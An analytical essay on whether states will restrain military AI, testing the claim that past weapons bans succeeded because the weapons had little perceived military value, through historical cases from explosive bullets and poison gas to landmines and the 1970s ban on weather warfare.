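# The perceived military value of AI and the low value of banned weapons

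## What is the argument that AI differs from the weapons that were banned?

In October 1995 states agreed on Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. The CCW is a 1980 treaty framework whose parties decide by consensus. The protocol is the standard example of a preventive ban, one that comes before a weapon has seen wide use in war. Armies gave up little because they did not need lasers that blinded people permanently. They kept their lasers for measuring distances and marking targets, and they could still dazzle an enemy briefly with devices that did no lasting damage.

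Governments speak of artificial intelligence (AI) quite differently. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, sent its commanders an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In the memo, the department predicts that AI will "redefine the character of military affairs" within a decade, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

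Some scholars see this contrast as a reason to doubt that a ban on AI weapons would succeed. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) argues that weapons that pick their own targets have far more in common with crossbows and submarines, which various authorities tried and failed to ban, than with blinding lasers. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, makes the more general argument in an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Neither Crootof nor Trabucco claims that states will accept no limits at all, but others often make that stronger claim, and it deserves scrutiny.

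### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. The weapons that states have successfully banned were weapons they thought of little military value.
2. That low value explains why the bans succeeded.
3. States believe that AI is decisive.
4. They will go on believing it.
5. Therefore states will not restrain AI.

"Value" here means perceived military value, which is how much a state's political and military leaders believe a weapon would add to their power, whether or not they are right. A decisive weapon is one that can settle who wins a war or dominates a rivalry. Restraint is a state's choice not to develop, deploy or use something it could have.

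The claim that the banned weapons seemed unimportant is a historical one, and the best evidence for it is what ministers and generals thought before they signed the bans. Signs of this include whether they had a research programme to cancel and whether their delegates objected. Later judgements are weaker evidence, because people soon assume that nobody wanted a weapon that nobody uses. Sources disagree, for example, about the value of poison gas. Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), a survey by an American military lawyer of attempts to regulate weapons, holds that gas never appeared to offer enough advantage to count as effective. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, rates it higher, because even the threat of gas forces enemy troops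 to fight in masks, which slows them and spoils their aim. Most states have nevertheless given it up.

Even if every banned weapon added little to what permitted weapons could do, something else might have made the bans work. Crootof, drawing on her own historical research and that of Watts, lists twelve conditions that favour a ban. They include the weapon's ineffectiveness, a narrow and clear prohibition, and public repugnance at the weapon. Blinding lasers met so many of these conditions that it is impossible to tell from that case which mattered most. Better evidence would come from useless weapons that states failed to ban and valuable ones that they did limit. CNAS treats a state's interest in arms control as a balance between a weapon's military value and its "horribleness", with value weighing most, and asks separately whether the states concerned could make an agreement work. Low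 value is therefore probably the largest single cause of the successful bans, but there is little reason to think it is the only one.

Strategy papers alone are weak evidence that militaries believe AI is decisive, because a ministry that wants money has every reason to make its projects sound important. Budgets and commanders' readiness to rely on a system in combat are better evidence. CNAS suspected in 2022 that much of the hype about AI did not match what armed forces were investing.

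Whether the belief in AI's military value will last can only be forecast, using evidence from past enthusiasms for new weapons, current wars, and research on the technology's dangers. CNAS expects opinions of AI to become more realistic as armies field it, though by then it may be too deeply integrated into their forces to remove. But experience does not always lower a weapon's reputation. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines had decades of campaigning behind it, yet in 2025 several European states announced or pursued plans to leave after fear of war had made mines look useful again. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, discusses this reversal in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026).

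The last step of the argument depends on a further assumption, that states never restrain a weapon they consider decisive. If low value explains every past success, that shows states give up weapons they can do without, but not that they give up nothing else. Nuclear weapons are the natural test, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs and still signed treaties that limited missiles and missile defences. Crootof herself cites nuclear weapons when she writes that states may regulate what they will not prohibit. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds many cases in which states delayed, abandoned or never built technologies of real strategic promise. Even a long list of such cases would not settle the matter, because a promising technology is not necessarily a decisive one.

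Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, has used this contrast to argue for one. In November 2015 its *Precedent for Preemption* conceded that blinding lasers would not have been a "groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could revolutionize it, and concluded that a ban on the latter was all the more pressing. Crootof objected that this leaves out whether states would be willing to agree. She is right, but her objection does not weaken the case for a ban, because the weapon most worth banning may well be the one that governments are least willing to give up.

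### Value, decisiveness and kinds of restraint

Perceived value matters more than actual value here because leaders have to decide on a ban before they know how useful the weapon will be. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Watts recounts that when the agreement came up for renewal in 1907, the aeroplane had arrived, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the original, did not ratify the new version. The prospects for aircraft had improved, but nobody had yet fought a war with them, so leaders would only find out later if they had misjudged their value.

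The difference between useful and decisive is harder to keep clear, because official language conflates the two. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* calls data and AI "decisive force multipliers". But a force multiplier makes existing troops and aircraft more effective, so the term describes usefulness. Watts more carefully distinguishes weapons that give access to a previously unreachable enemy from weapons that secure dominance or outright victory. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons belong in the first group because they reach soldiers inside bunkers as few other weapons can. The atomic bomb is his main example of the second.

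His example of incendiary weapons suggests that states may decline to ban a weapon that is merely useful, so AI could remain lawful even if it proves less important than advertised. Flamethrowers do not decide wars, and the suffering they cause is notorious, yet states agreed only to restrict the use of incendiaries near civilians and left them lawful against enemy soldiers. Landmines and cluster munitions are partial counterexamples, since many states renounced both after using them widely, although the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in them, resisted doing so.

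The word "ban" is equally loose. Arms control can stop a state from acquiring a technology, developing or stockpiling a weapon, owning more than a set number, or only using it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but let states keep stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also prohibited production and possession, and gave an international organisation the power to inspect. Protocol IV forbids the use and transfer of blinding lasers. The choice among these limits would matter a great deal for AI. A state that promised never to let a machine choose human targets could still train any model it liked, whereas a limit on development would have to apply before the state knew what it was giving up.

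Countries can also restrain themselves without a treaty. During the First World War, Germany unilaterally withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one. CNAS also credits the United States and the Soviet Union with tacit restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, and finds that a limit's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. Fear of retaliation in kind has mattered more. A deadlocked negotiation is therefore good evidence that a treaty is unlikely, but much weaker evidence that countries will not restrain themselves.

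### Three things called military AI

People use "military AI" to mean at least three different things, and the argument differs for each. The discussion so far has treated them as one thing with a single value.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example would be a drone that keeps hunting for tanks after jamming has cut its radio link. The value of such weapons is immediate and local. Crootof notes that they are most useful where a human could not survive or react in time, and according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, they already cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their dangers also arise close to the battlefield. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists wrong targets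 in unfamiliar conditions, unpredictable behaviour that escalates a conflict, and decisions too opaque for anyone to be held accountable.

A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action, and people formally decide. For example, a program might search thousands of satellite pictures and give a staff officer a list of suspected missile launchers. It works quickly through far more material than any staff could read. The typical danger is that the officer approves the list without the time or knowledge to check it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this program, because a person still gives the order, even if that person's judgement has become a formality.

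Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models and their expected successors, up to systems that exceed human ability. One example would be a model that could design weapons, break into computer networks and plan campaigns better than any general staff. Its attraction is the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Its gravest danger also sets it apart from banned weapons such as blinding lasers, which pose no comparable threat to the states that build them. Maas considers the possibility of "unaligned" AI, a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. If such a system led to catastrophe, its owner would suffer along with everyone else.

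Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. The success of drones in Ukraine bears on the value of autonomous weapons, but it is hardly evidence that a future general-purpose model would let one country dominate the rest. Willingness to limit one also does not imply willingness to limit another. An army might refuse to give up its drones but accept limits on a system that it feared it could not control. Or it might agree to keep humans in charge of every strike while its government raced to build the most powerful model.

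Recent official vocabulary has made the confusion worse. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the US federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI by November 2026, although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's frontier AI organisation is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. A count of official statements about the importance of "super intelligence" will therefore include remarks about drone software and maintenance schedules.

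AI would be difficult to ban even if it had no more military value than a blinding laser, because it is a general-purpose technology. CNAS compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and likens a ban on AI to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Any soldier could understand the rule "no gas," but governments would argue over which software counts as AI. Many parties would have to comply, because civilian companies develop much of the technology and many countries have access to it. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a bomb that uses AI can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a state could install new software as soon as inspectors left.

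These are strong reasons to expect no ban on military AI as a whole, but weaker reasons to expect no limits on particular uses. States in the industrial age never renounced chemistry, but they outlawed exploding bullets and, later, poison gas. Protocol IV prohibits one use of lasers and allows others, such as rangefinding and eye surgery.

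## How useful were the weapons that states agreed to give up?

The argument begins with two historical claims, that states saw little use in the weapons they banned and that this is why the bans worked. Three studies have compared past attempts to control weapons to find out why some succeed and others fail. All three give great weight to a weapon's effectiveness, but they use the term in slightly different senses. The difference matters because several of the banned weapons worked rather well.

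### Three explanations of successful bans

Watts proposes six properties of a weapon that may affect whether states will give it up. He thinks effectiveness may be the most important, since weapons exist to impose one side's will on the other. The second is deployment, since states give up a weapon more easily if they have not yet built it into their forces. The third is medical compatibility, meaning whether army surgeons know how to treat the wounds. They can treat damage from bullets and metal splinters, and weapons that cause it have mostly stayed lawful, whereas states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the existing military order, nearly always reach the battlefield whatever the established powers do. The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, which Watts reads as an attempt to protect mounted nobles, was an early failure to stop such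 a weapon. Notoriety, or public disgust, makes a ban easier. Novelty has no consistent effect, since states accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but refused them for submarines.

Watts admits that the theory fits the evidence only loosely. It implies that poison should be hard to regulate because it is highly disruptive, yet states have long accepted rules against it. He suggests that poison disrupts politics, through assassination, more than it disrupts battles. He also accepts that religion, timing and even personalities can matter more than any property of the weapon. With six criteria and this many exceptions, the theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so it is more useful as a checklist than for making predictions.

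Crootof studied outright bans and found eight characteristics that successful ones share. Two concern the weapon's value, namely whether it is effective and whether something else could do the same job. She grants that permanently blinding lasers may be effective, but says they are not "uniquely effective". By that test, a state can give up an effective weapon if it keeps another that serves the same purpose. Her other characteristics include unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, a clear and narrow rule, earlier regulation and an active public campaign. She also lists the commitment of the states concerned, which is nearly circular because a government's willingness to accept a ban is what needs explaining.

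Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who wrote the CNAS study, built on both models. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes gruesome wounds, harm to civilians, the danger that the weapon might turn a crisis into a war, and threats to the social order. The feasibility of a ban then depends on whether the line is clear, whether troops can stay within it in combat, whether states can check on one another, and how many states must take part. They give military value the most weight, but warn that it is "oversimplified" to suggest that states cannot ban a weapon if it has any military value.

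The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because CNAS drew on Watts and Crootof and all three used much the same history. The cases therefore need to be examined one by one.

| Weapon and date of ban | Value claimed at the time | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Blowing up ammunition wagons; adding to infantry firepower | Ordinary bullets; artillery shells | Armies avoid bullets meant to explode in the body, but use other small explosive rounds |
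| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Stopping a charging enemy, according to Britain | Fully jacketed bullets | Britain joined in 1907; armies have mostly complied |
| Biological weapons, 1925 (use) and 1972 (possession) | Mass casualties; limited battlefield use, according to the United States in 1969 | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Near-universal renunciation, but a large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 (use) and 1993 (possession) | Breaking the deadlock of trench warfare; hampering troops | High explosive | Major armies did not gas each other in the Second World War; weaker opponents fared worse |
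| Anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | Slowing attackers and guarding borders | Anti-vehicle mines | Most states joined; five European states later left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Hitting spread-out targets such as airfields | Single warheads; exempted munitions with few bomblets | Several non-members still use them; Lithuania left in 2025 |

### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, for use against enemy ammunition stores. An 1867 version also exploded on hitting soft targets, including people. Russia then proposed that all states give up such bullets, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

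Some states wanted explosive bullets. Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria had developed their own, and the inventor of the British army's version thought that every army would inevitably adopt something similar. That was a reasonable guess, since explosive shells were already replacing solid shot in artillery. Britain cared less about this particular bullet than about new technology in general, which it relied on to make up for its small army. It signed a narrow ban that applied only in wars between the parties.

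Armies have kept only part of the promise. They now fire tracer ammunition, exploding bullets meant for equipment, and small grenades, all of which technically break the declaration, according to CNAS. But they have not commonly used bullets intended to explode inside a person. This was the easiest part of the promise to keep, because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action.

Expanding bullets fit the claim less well, because Britain, a great power, insisted it needed them. A soft or hollow point makes the bullet flatten in the body and tear a wider wound. British veterans of the 1895 Chitral campaign, on India's north-west frontier, had complained that their new small-calibre rifle did not stop determined attackers. At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, Major General Sir John Ardagh repeated the complaint in openly racist terms, saying that a "civilized" soldier would lie down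 when hit while a "barbarian" would keep charging. The Dutch, who also fought colonial wars, reported that fully jacketed bullets served them well because these penetrated stockades and jungle cover. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

Ardagh's public case does not fully explain Britain's vote. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* bound its parties only in wars with one another, so Britain could have signed it and kept using the bullets in its colonies. Ardagh acknowledged that he would have accepted such a rule if he had not doubted whether Britain's existing bullet was good enough for "civilized" warfare as well. The British army therefore saw a use for expanding bullets against European troops.

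The UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records that Britain joined anyway in August 1907. By then it had dropped its plans to use the bullets, and a new Liberal government wanted to be seen as supporting arms control. Britain's military delegates still feared facing an enemy whose bullets had more stopping power, and they advised signing only if everyone else did.

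*Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, by Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, attributes the ban on expanding bullets largely to a media spectacle about the wounds they caused in British colonial wars. This publicity helps explain why delegates singled out one bullet when other modern rifle ammunition also inflicted terrible injuries. The outrage met little resistance because few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets. Most of the governments voting lost nothing from the ban, and it inconvenienced a rival. A weapon's perceived value can therefore be high for one state and close to zero for the others voting on whether to ban it.

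Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, find that states have widely adhered to the ban and that it has become customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they signed. The United States disputes this and has used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorist operations. Police forces prefer them because they are more likely to stop the target and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly gone without these useful bullets for more than a century, and they can do so because the permitted kind is still effective.

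### Biological and chemical weapons

When the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of bacteriological weapons, few states had any. Japan later used them in China, causing as many as 500,000 casualties by an estimate that Watts cites. The weapons could evidently kill on a great scale, but this did not show that a modern army could win battles with them.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which meant closing a working American programme and destroying its stocks. His government had concluded that the weapons were of limited use on the battlefield. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and Nixon called their consequences unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. The United States could already answer an attack with nuclear weapons. It also had reason to discourage a cheap means of mass killing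 that would help a poor state more than a superpower. A government may therefore want to ban a weapon partly because it would be too useful to others.

The American decision is good evidence that the banned weapons had low value, because officials reached their judgement before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and had something to lose. But the Soviet Union is good evidence against the claim, because it was building a second generation of biological weapons as it signed the convention, which outlawed developing and stockpiling them. CNAS describes the Soviet programme as massive and says that it continued into the 1990s. The convention provided no inspectors to look for it, and biological weapons require the same skills and materials as medical research. Both governments had nuclear weapons, yet they came to very different conclusions about biological ones. Low value explains Nixon's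 choice, but it cannot explain why the Soviet Union signed, since signing constrained it little when nobody could check compliance.

Armies had much more experience with gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters near Ypres, Belgium. The cloud killed or injured some 6,000 French soldiers and broke their line, but the Germans hesitated to advance into their own gas and failed to exploit the gap. By the end of the war, the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. CNAS puts the deaths from gas at about 90,000, which is less than 1 per cent of the war's dead. Against troops with masks, gas was a serious nuisance but did not decide the outcome.

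The main powers nevertheless kept gas. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Many states had declared that the Geneva Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first. Britain planned to use it against ports that a German invasion force had captured, and the United States considered it for the invasion of Japan, so both still saw a military use for it. Even while their air forces were destroying cities, the major armies did not use gas against one another in any significant way, because each side expected retaliation in kind and no lasting gain.

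States showed less restraint when retaliation was unlikely. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale in gas chambers but did not use it on the battlefield. Decades later, the Syrian government gassed its own people, many of them civilians without masks. Fear of retaliation does not always prevent chemical attacks, however. CNAS reports that both sides used chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War.

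Gas is therefore of little military use against an army that has masks and gas of its own, but of considerable use against people who have neither. This reconciles the CNAS study's statement that gas is valuable because it forces troops to fight in protective gear with its statement that gas offered no significant advantage in the Second World War. It also complicates the claim about why the ban worked, since gas was of low value among the great powers partly because they all had it. Most states later gave up their stocks as well, and by 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of those declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

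### Landmines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions fit the claim that banned weapons had little military value least well, because armies had relied on both for decades. They are Watts's main examples of widely deployed weapons, which he calls "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof". The pressure to ban them came from the harm they did to civilians. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they went on killing people long after the wars had ended. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and in many common types between 5 and 15 per cent of the bomblets fail to explode. The United States and Britain dropped about 380,000 bomblets during the Kosovo air campaign of 1999. Even a 5 per cent failure rate would have left about 19,000 live bomblets on the ground.

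CNAS shows that both treaties are less absolute than they look because of what their definitions leave out. The 1997 mine treaty permits mines that vehicles set off, including those with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. The 2008 convention exempts weapons that release fewer than ten heavy bomblets, if each one seeks out a single target and can disable itself. Australia made sure that the final wording would not cover one of its artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank munitions. States could renounce the weapons in general because they had kept the versions they most wanted.

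Many governments in the 1990s may also have felt that they were giving up weapons they did not use. That feeling faded as Russia became more threatening. Finland and Ukraine suggested in 2014 that they might leave the mine treaty, and several governments withdrew from weapons treaties after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, arguing that a country preparing its defence should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. In the same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed to be free to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia,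 announced in April that it also planned to leave. All five countries had left the mine treaty by February 2026.

These withdrawals are better evidence that value matters than any comparison between weapons, because the mines, the injuries and the wording of the treaty had stayed the same while the threat had grown. Such reversals have a long history. In 1523, Henry VIII of England forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun, but when he went to war with France twenty years later, he opened gun ownership to every male aged 16 or over. Danger does not always undo a ban, however. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay in the mine treaty, as did the great majority of the treaty's other members.

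### The problem of hindsight

Six weapons make a small sample, and the cases are not independent, because each success made the next one easier regardless of the weapon's military value. The ban on expanding bullets built on the earlier ban on explosive bullets. The treaties on gas and germs drew on an ancient taboo against poison, and the campaign against cluster munitions built on the one against landmines.

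A ban can also lower a weapon's value, because once armies abandon it, nobody improves it, trains with it or builds a career on it. Ardagh reasoned in 1899 that the ban on explosive bullets had lasted because they had never become integral to military tactics. But one reason they never became integral is that states banned them only five years after the Russian army introduced its version. His observation is equally consistent with low value preserving a ban and with a ban keeping value low.

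Campaigners also make the evidence harder to interpret. Watts observes that they have learned to publish detailed studies of a weapon's military effects, especially its failings. The studies may well be right, but a minister who calls a weapon obsolete on the day of signing may have been persuaded by the campaign, or may be using the claim to justify a decision made for other reasons.

A weapon's expected military value did not always determine whether states banned it. In 1899, according to CNAS, many people thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, yet delegates at The Hague rejected a Russian proposal to outlaw them. States outlawed weather warfare in 1977 even though some officials had expected it to decide wars.

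Despite these objections, states have rarely agreed to ban a weapon that did something important which no permitted weapon could do. Most of the weapons they gave up were militarily marginal, meaning that they added little to what lawful weapons could already do, which is a much weaker description than "useless". The first claim in the argument is sound only if "little military value" means marginal in this sense, and even then the Soviet germ programme and the return of landmines show that governments can disagree about a weapon's value or change their minds. The second claim needs more qualification, because fear of reprisal, a simple rule and public anger all helped, and there are too few cases to say how much each contributed. For AI, the precedents suggest that whether substitutes exist matters more than whether the technology is useful. An army might give up software that picks human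 targets if people with other lawful weapons could do nearly as well, but it would be much harder to persuade if only the software could react in time.

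## Why was weather warfare banned after being expected to decide wars?

In 1947 an American general predicted that control over rain would bring control over the world. Thirty years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against using the weather as a weapon. Formerly secret American records suggest that governments no longer shared the general's belief when they signed, so the treaty does not seem to contradict the claim that states only ban weapons they consider marginal.

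### Cloud seeding and its early promise

Droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below freezing, because they usually need a particle to freeze around. Cloud seeding supplies the particles, or chills the droplets so sharply that they freeze without any. *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (Fleming, 2006) traces the method to the General Electric laboratory in Schenectady, New York. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher there, dropped dry ice into a home freezer and saw his breath turn into millions of ice crystals. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide smoke had a similar effect. That November Schaefer scattered six pounds of dry ice from a rented aeroplane and left streaks of snow along a three-mile path.

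Freezing also releases heat, which can make the air in a cloud rise faster and draw in moist air from below. The cloud then grows until it collapses in a shower. This works only on a cloud that is already building, so seeding cannot bring rain from a clear sky.

Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate who supervised the work, spoke of redirecting hurricanes and turning the arid Southwest into farmland. If he was right, a little dry ice could set off a chain reaction in the clouds that released as much energy as an atomic bomb. General Electric, afraid of lawsuits over floods, handed the research to the military.

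General George Kenney, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, said in 1947 that the first nation to forecast air masses accurately and control precipitation would "dominate the globe". Rear Admiral Luis De Florez, quoted in a 1961 newspaper column, wanted an effort equal to the Manhattan Project and thought weather control could ruin an enemy's harvests and slow its industry. In 1954 President Eisenhower's weather adviser, Howard Orville, described sending cloud-seeding crystals by balloon on the jet stream to bog down an enemy's army, but he expected full control of the weather to take decades of research.

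The evidence behind these hopes was poor from the start. At a symposium in 1951, Langmuir said that seeding had apparently turned a hurricane towards Georgia. When Charles Hosler, a young meteorologist, pointed out that forecasters had already predicted the turn, Langmuir told him he was too stupid to deserve an explanation. New York City had hired a rainmaker to fill its reservoirs and at first announced that he had succeeded. When people in the Catskill Mountains claimed more than $2 million for floods and other damage, the city commissioned a survey to show that seeding did not work. The city could argue both positions because nobody could tell how much rain would have fallen without seeding.

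### Operation Popeye

The United States used cloud seeding as a weapon over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of mostly unpaved roads by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. The fullest account is a secret briefing that Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster gave two senators in March 1974, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Weather Modification* (1974). The monsoon turned the roads to mud every summer, and the planners had the modest aim of making the mud start earlier and last longer. They also hoped to cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

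In October 1966 a trial over Laos seeded 56 clouds, and more than 85 per cent of them reacted as hoped. The American commander in the Pacific concluded that rainmaking could be a "valuable tactical weapon". Between March 1967 and July 1972, aircrews flew 2,602 sorties and dropped 47,409 flares, which gave off silver or lead iodide smoke. The programme cost about $3.6 million a year.

The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. It had too few rain gauges to measure the increase, so it based the estimate on the number of seeding flares and the physical properties of the air. According to Medic in the Green Time's *Operation Popeye* (2015), scientists dismissed the figure as a guess and objected that the enemy's difficulties were normal for the season.

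Soyster's own figures show why they could not be persuaded. At the start of April 1971, sensors in eastern Laos detected more than 9,000 supply movements a week, and by the end of June they detected fewer than 900. One of the sharpest weekly falls came during the busiest seeding that June, but another came during a typhoon, and the monsoon was setting in throughout. Aerial reconnaissance confirmed serious water damage on 46 of the 329 stretches of road under or near seeded clouds. Soyster gave no figure for roads under unseeded clouds, so the 46 prove very little. A proper trial would have seeded a random selection of the suitable clouds and left the rest alone. The crews could usually seed every suitable cloud in a river basin, which made sense in a war but left no unseeded clouds for comparison.

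Heavy natural rainfall made the problem worse. The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine, puts annual rainfall on the Laotian side of the border mountains at up to 160 inches, and Soyster admitted that rainfall naturally varied from year to year by more than seeding could add. Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official for East Asia, told the senators that he would not notice the difference between 21 inches of rain and 23. Soyster called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable". Kenney had expected weather control to lead to world domination, but the air force used it to supplement bombing, and carried on because it seemed to help and cost little.

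The columnist Jack Anderson exposed the operation in March 1971. A year later Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told the Senate that the United States had never used weather modification over North Vietnam, a statement he had to correct in January 1974. By then the Senate had voted 82 to 10 for a resolution, sponsored by Senator Claiborne Pell, that urged the government to seek a treaty. The resolution's draft treaty would have banned all hostile use of environmental modification and any research directed to it.

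### The Pentagon's verdict

On 25 January 1974, the day Pell opened hearings on his treaty, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the subject. The resulting report, *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*, rated the armed forces' existing capabilities as low in its executive summary. The Pentagon called the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain, which scientists understood best. Its only two operational programmes cleared fog. It saw limited military use for changing the climate, since nobody could predict the size of the effect and an enemy would probably notice.

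The department considered its existing capabilities marginal, but it was much less dismissive of what might become possible. Its list of operations of "major military significance" included changing the level of precipitation, creating or suppressing fog, and strengthening or weakening cyclones. It also thought that disturbing the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, could disrupt radio communications and the detection of missile launches. It said the United States had to continue research to avoid technological surprise, and attached an annex on a comprehensive Soviet programme.

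Armies could also get much of the benefit of weather control in other ways. The department listed radar bombing, infrared sensors and better landing systems, all of which let forces fight in bad weather. If an enemy learned to control the weather, the United States could respond with anything from conventional to nuclear war.

That August, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff explained in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare* why even techniques that worked would disappoint. He called rainmaking a "weapon of opportunity" because it depended on the right clouds happening to appear when rain would help. Climate modification might also do unforeseen and irreversible harm to the country that tried it.

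### From summit to treaty

At the Moscow summit of July 1974, President Nixon agreed to discuss limits with the Soviet Union. His officials considered accepting no restraints, banning only techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, or banning all hostile uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred no restraints but would accept the partial ban, which they thought would not seriously damage America's military posture. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the full ban.

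Guhin pointed out that the middle option would outlaw everything "except the things we know how to do and have done", namely tactical rainmaking and fog control. The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* record that Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, pressed his colleagues on what they would be giving up. They told him it was mostly things like tidal waves that nobody could yet produce. Kissinger then advised President Ford, in a memo with the same title as Guhin's paper, that the military case for keeping rainmaking "does not appear very strong". He still recommended the middle option for the first talks, partly because a few aircraft seeding clouds would be hard to detect. Ford agreed, as Kissinger recorded in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277*.

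The Soviet Union took a much broader proposal to the United Nations without waiting for those talks. The General Assembly referred it to the disarmament committee by 126 votes to none, according to the Carnegie Council. Guhin had warned that simply opposing the Soviet initiative would make the United States look insincere and leave the lead to Moscow. In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and after further negotiation the General Assembly adopted the ENMOD convention in December 1976. It opened for signature in May 1977 and came into force in October 1978, when Laos, where American crews had been seeding clouds six years earlier, became the twentieth state to ratify it.

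ENMOD's main rule is close to the American middle option. It forbids the hostile use of environmental modification techniques to cause destruction, damage or injury to another party if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Any one of the three is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the negotiators' definitions in its *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious disruption or harm to people, resources or other assets.

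The convention therefore permits brief, local and minor effects, such as clearing fog from a target. It also permits research and peaceful use, and it protects only states that have joined. Operation Popeye is a borderline case. A single seeding usually worked for half an hour, but under ideal conditions continuous seeding could affect an area 20 miles across, or roughly 800 square kilometres, and the campaign was meant to prolong a season. If ENMOD had been in force and the countries involved had joined it, a lawyer could reasonably have argued that the operation broke it.

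States have shown little interest in the treaty since. They have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992, and when the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes. The 1992 conference confirmed that the ban covers herbicides if their use upsets a region's ecological balance. Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member is unlikely to allow action against itself, as Joanna Jarose points out in the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025).

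### Why governments agreed

Weather warfare had failed to show results in Vietnam, so banning it meant giving up little. By 1974 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could object to detailed talks because they might "stimulate military interest where there is none today", according to the Ad Hoc Interagency Group's *Illustrative Scenarios for Bilateral U.S.-Soviet Talks on Environmental Warfare*. The claim that there was no interest is an exaggeration, given the Joint Chiefs' reluctance, but no agency would have made it about missiles. Still, poor results alone don't explain the treaty, since armies abandon many useless weapons without one, and the air force had stopped seeding clouds over Indochina two years before the talks.

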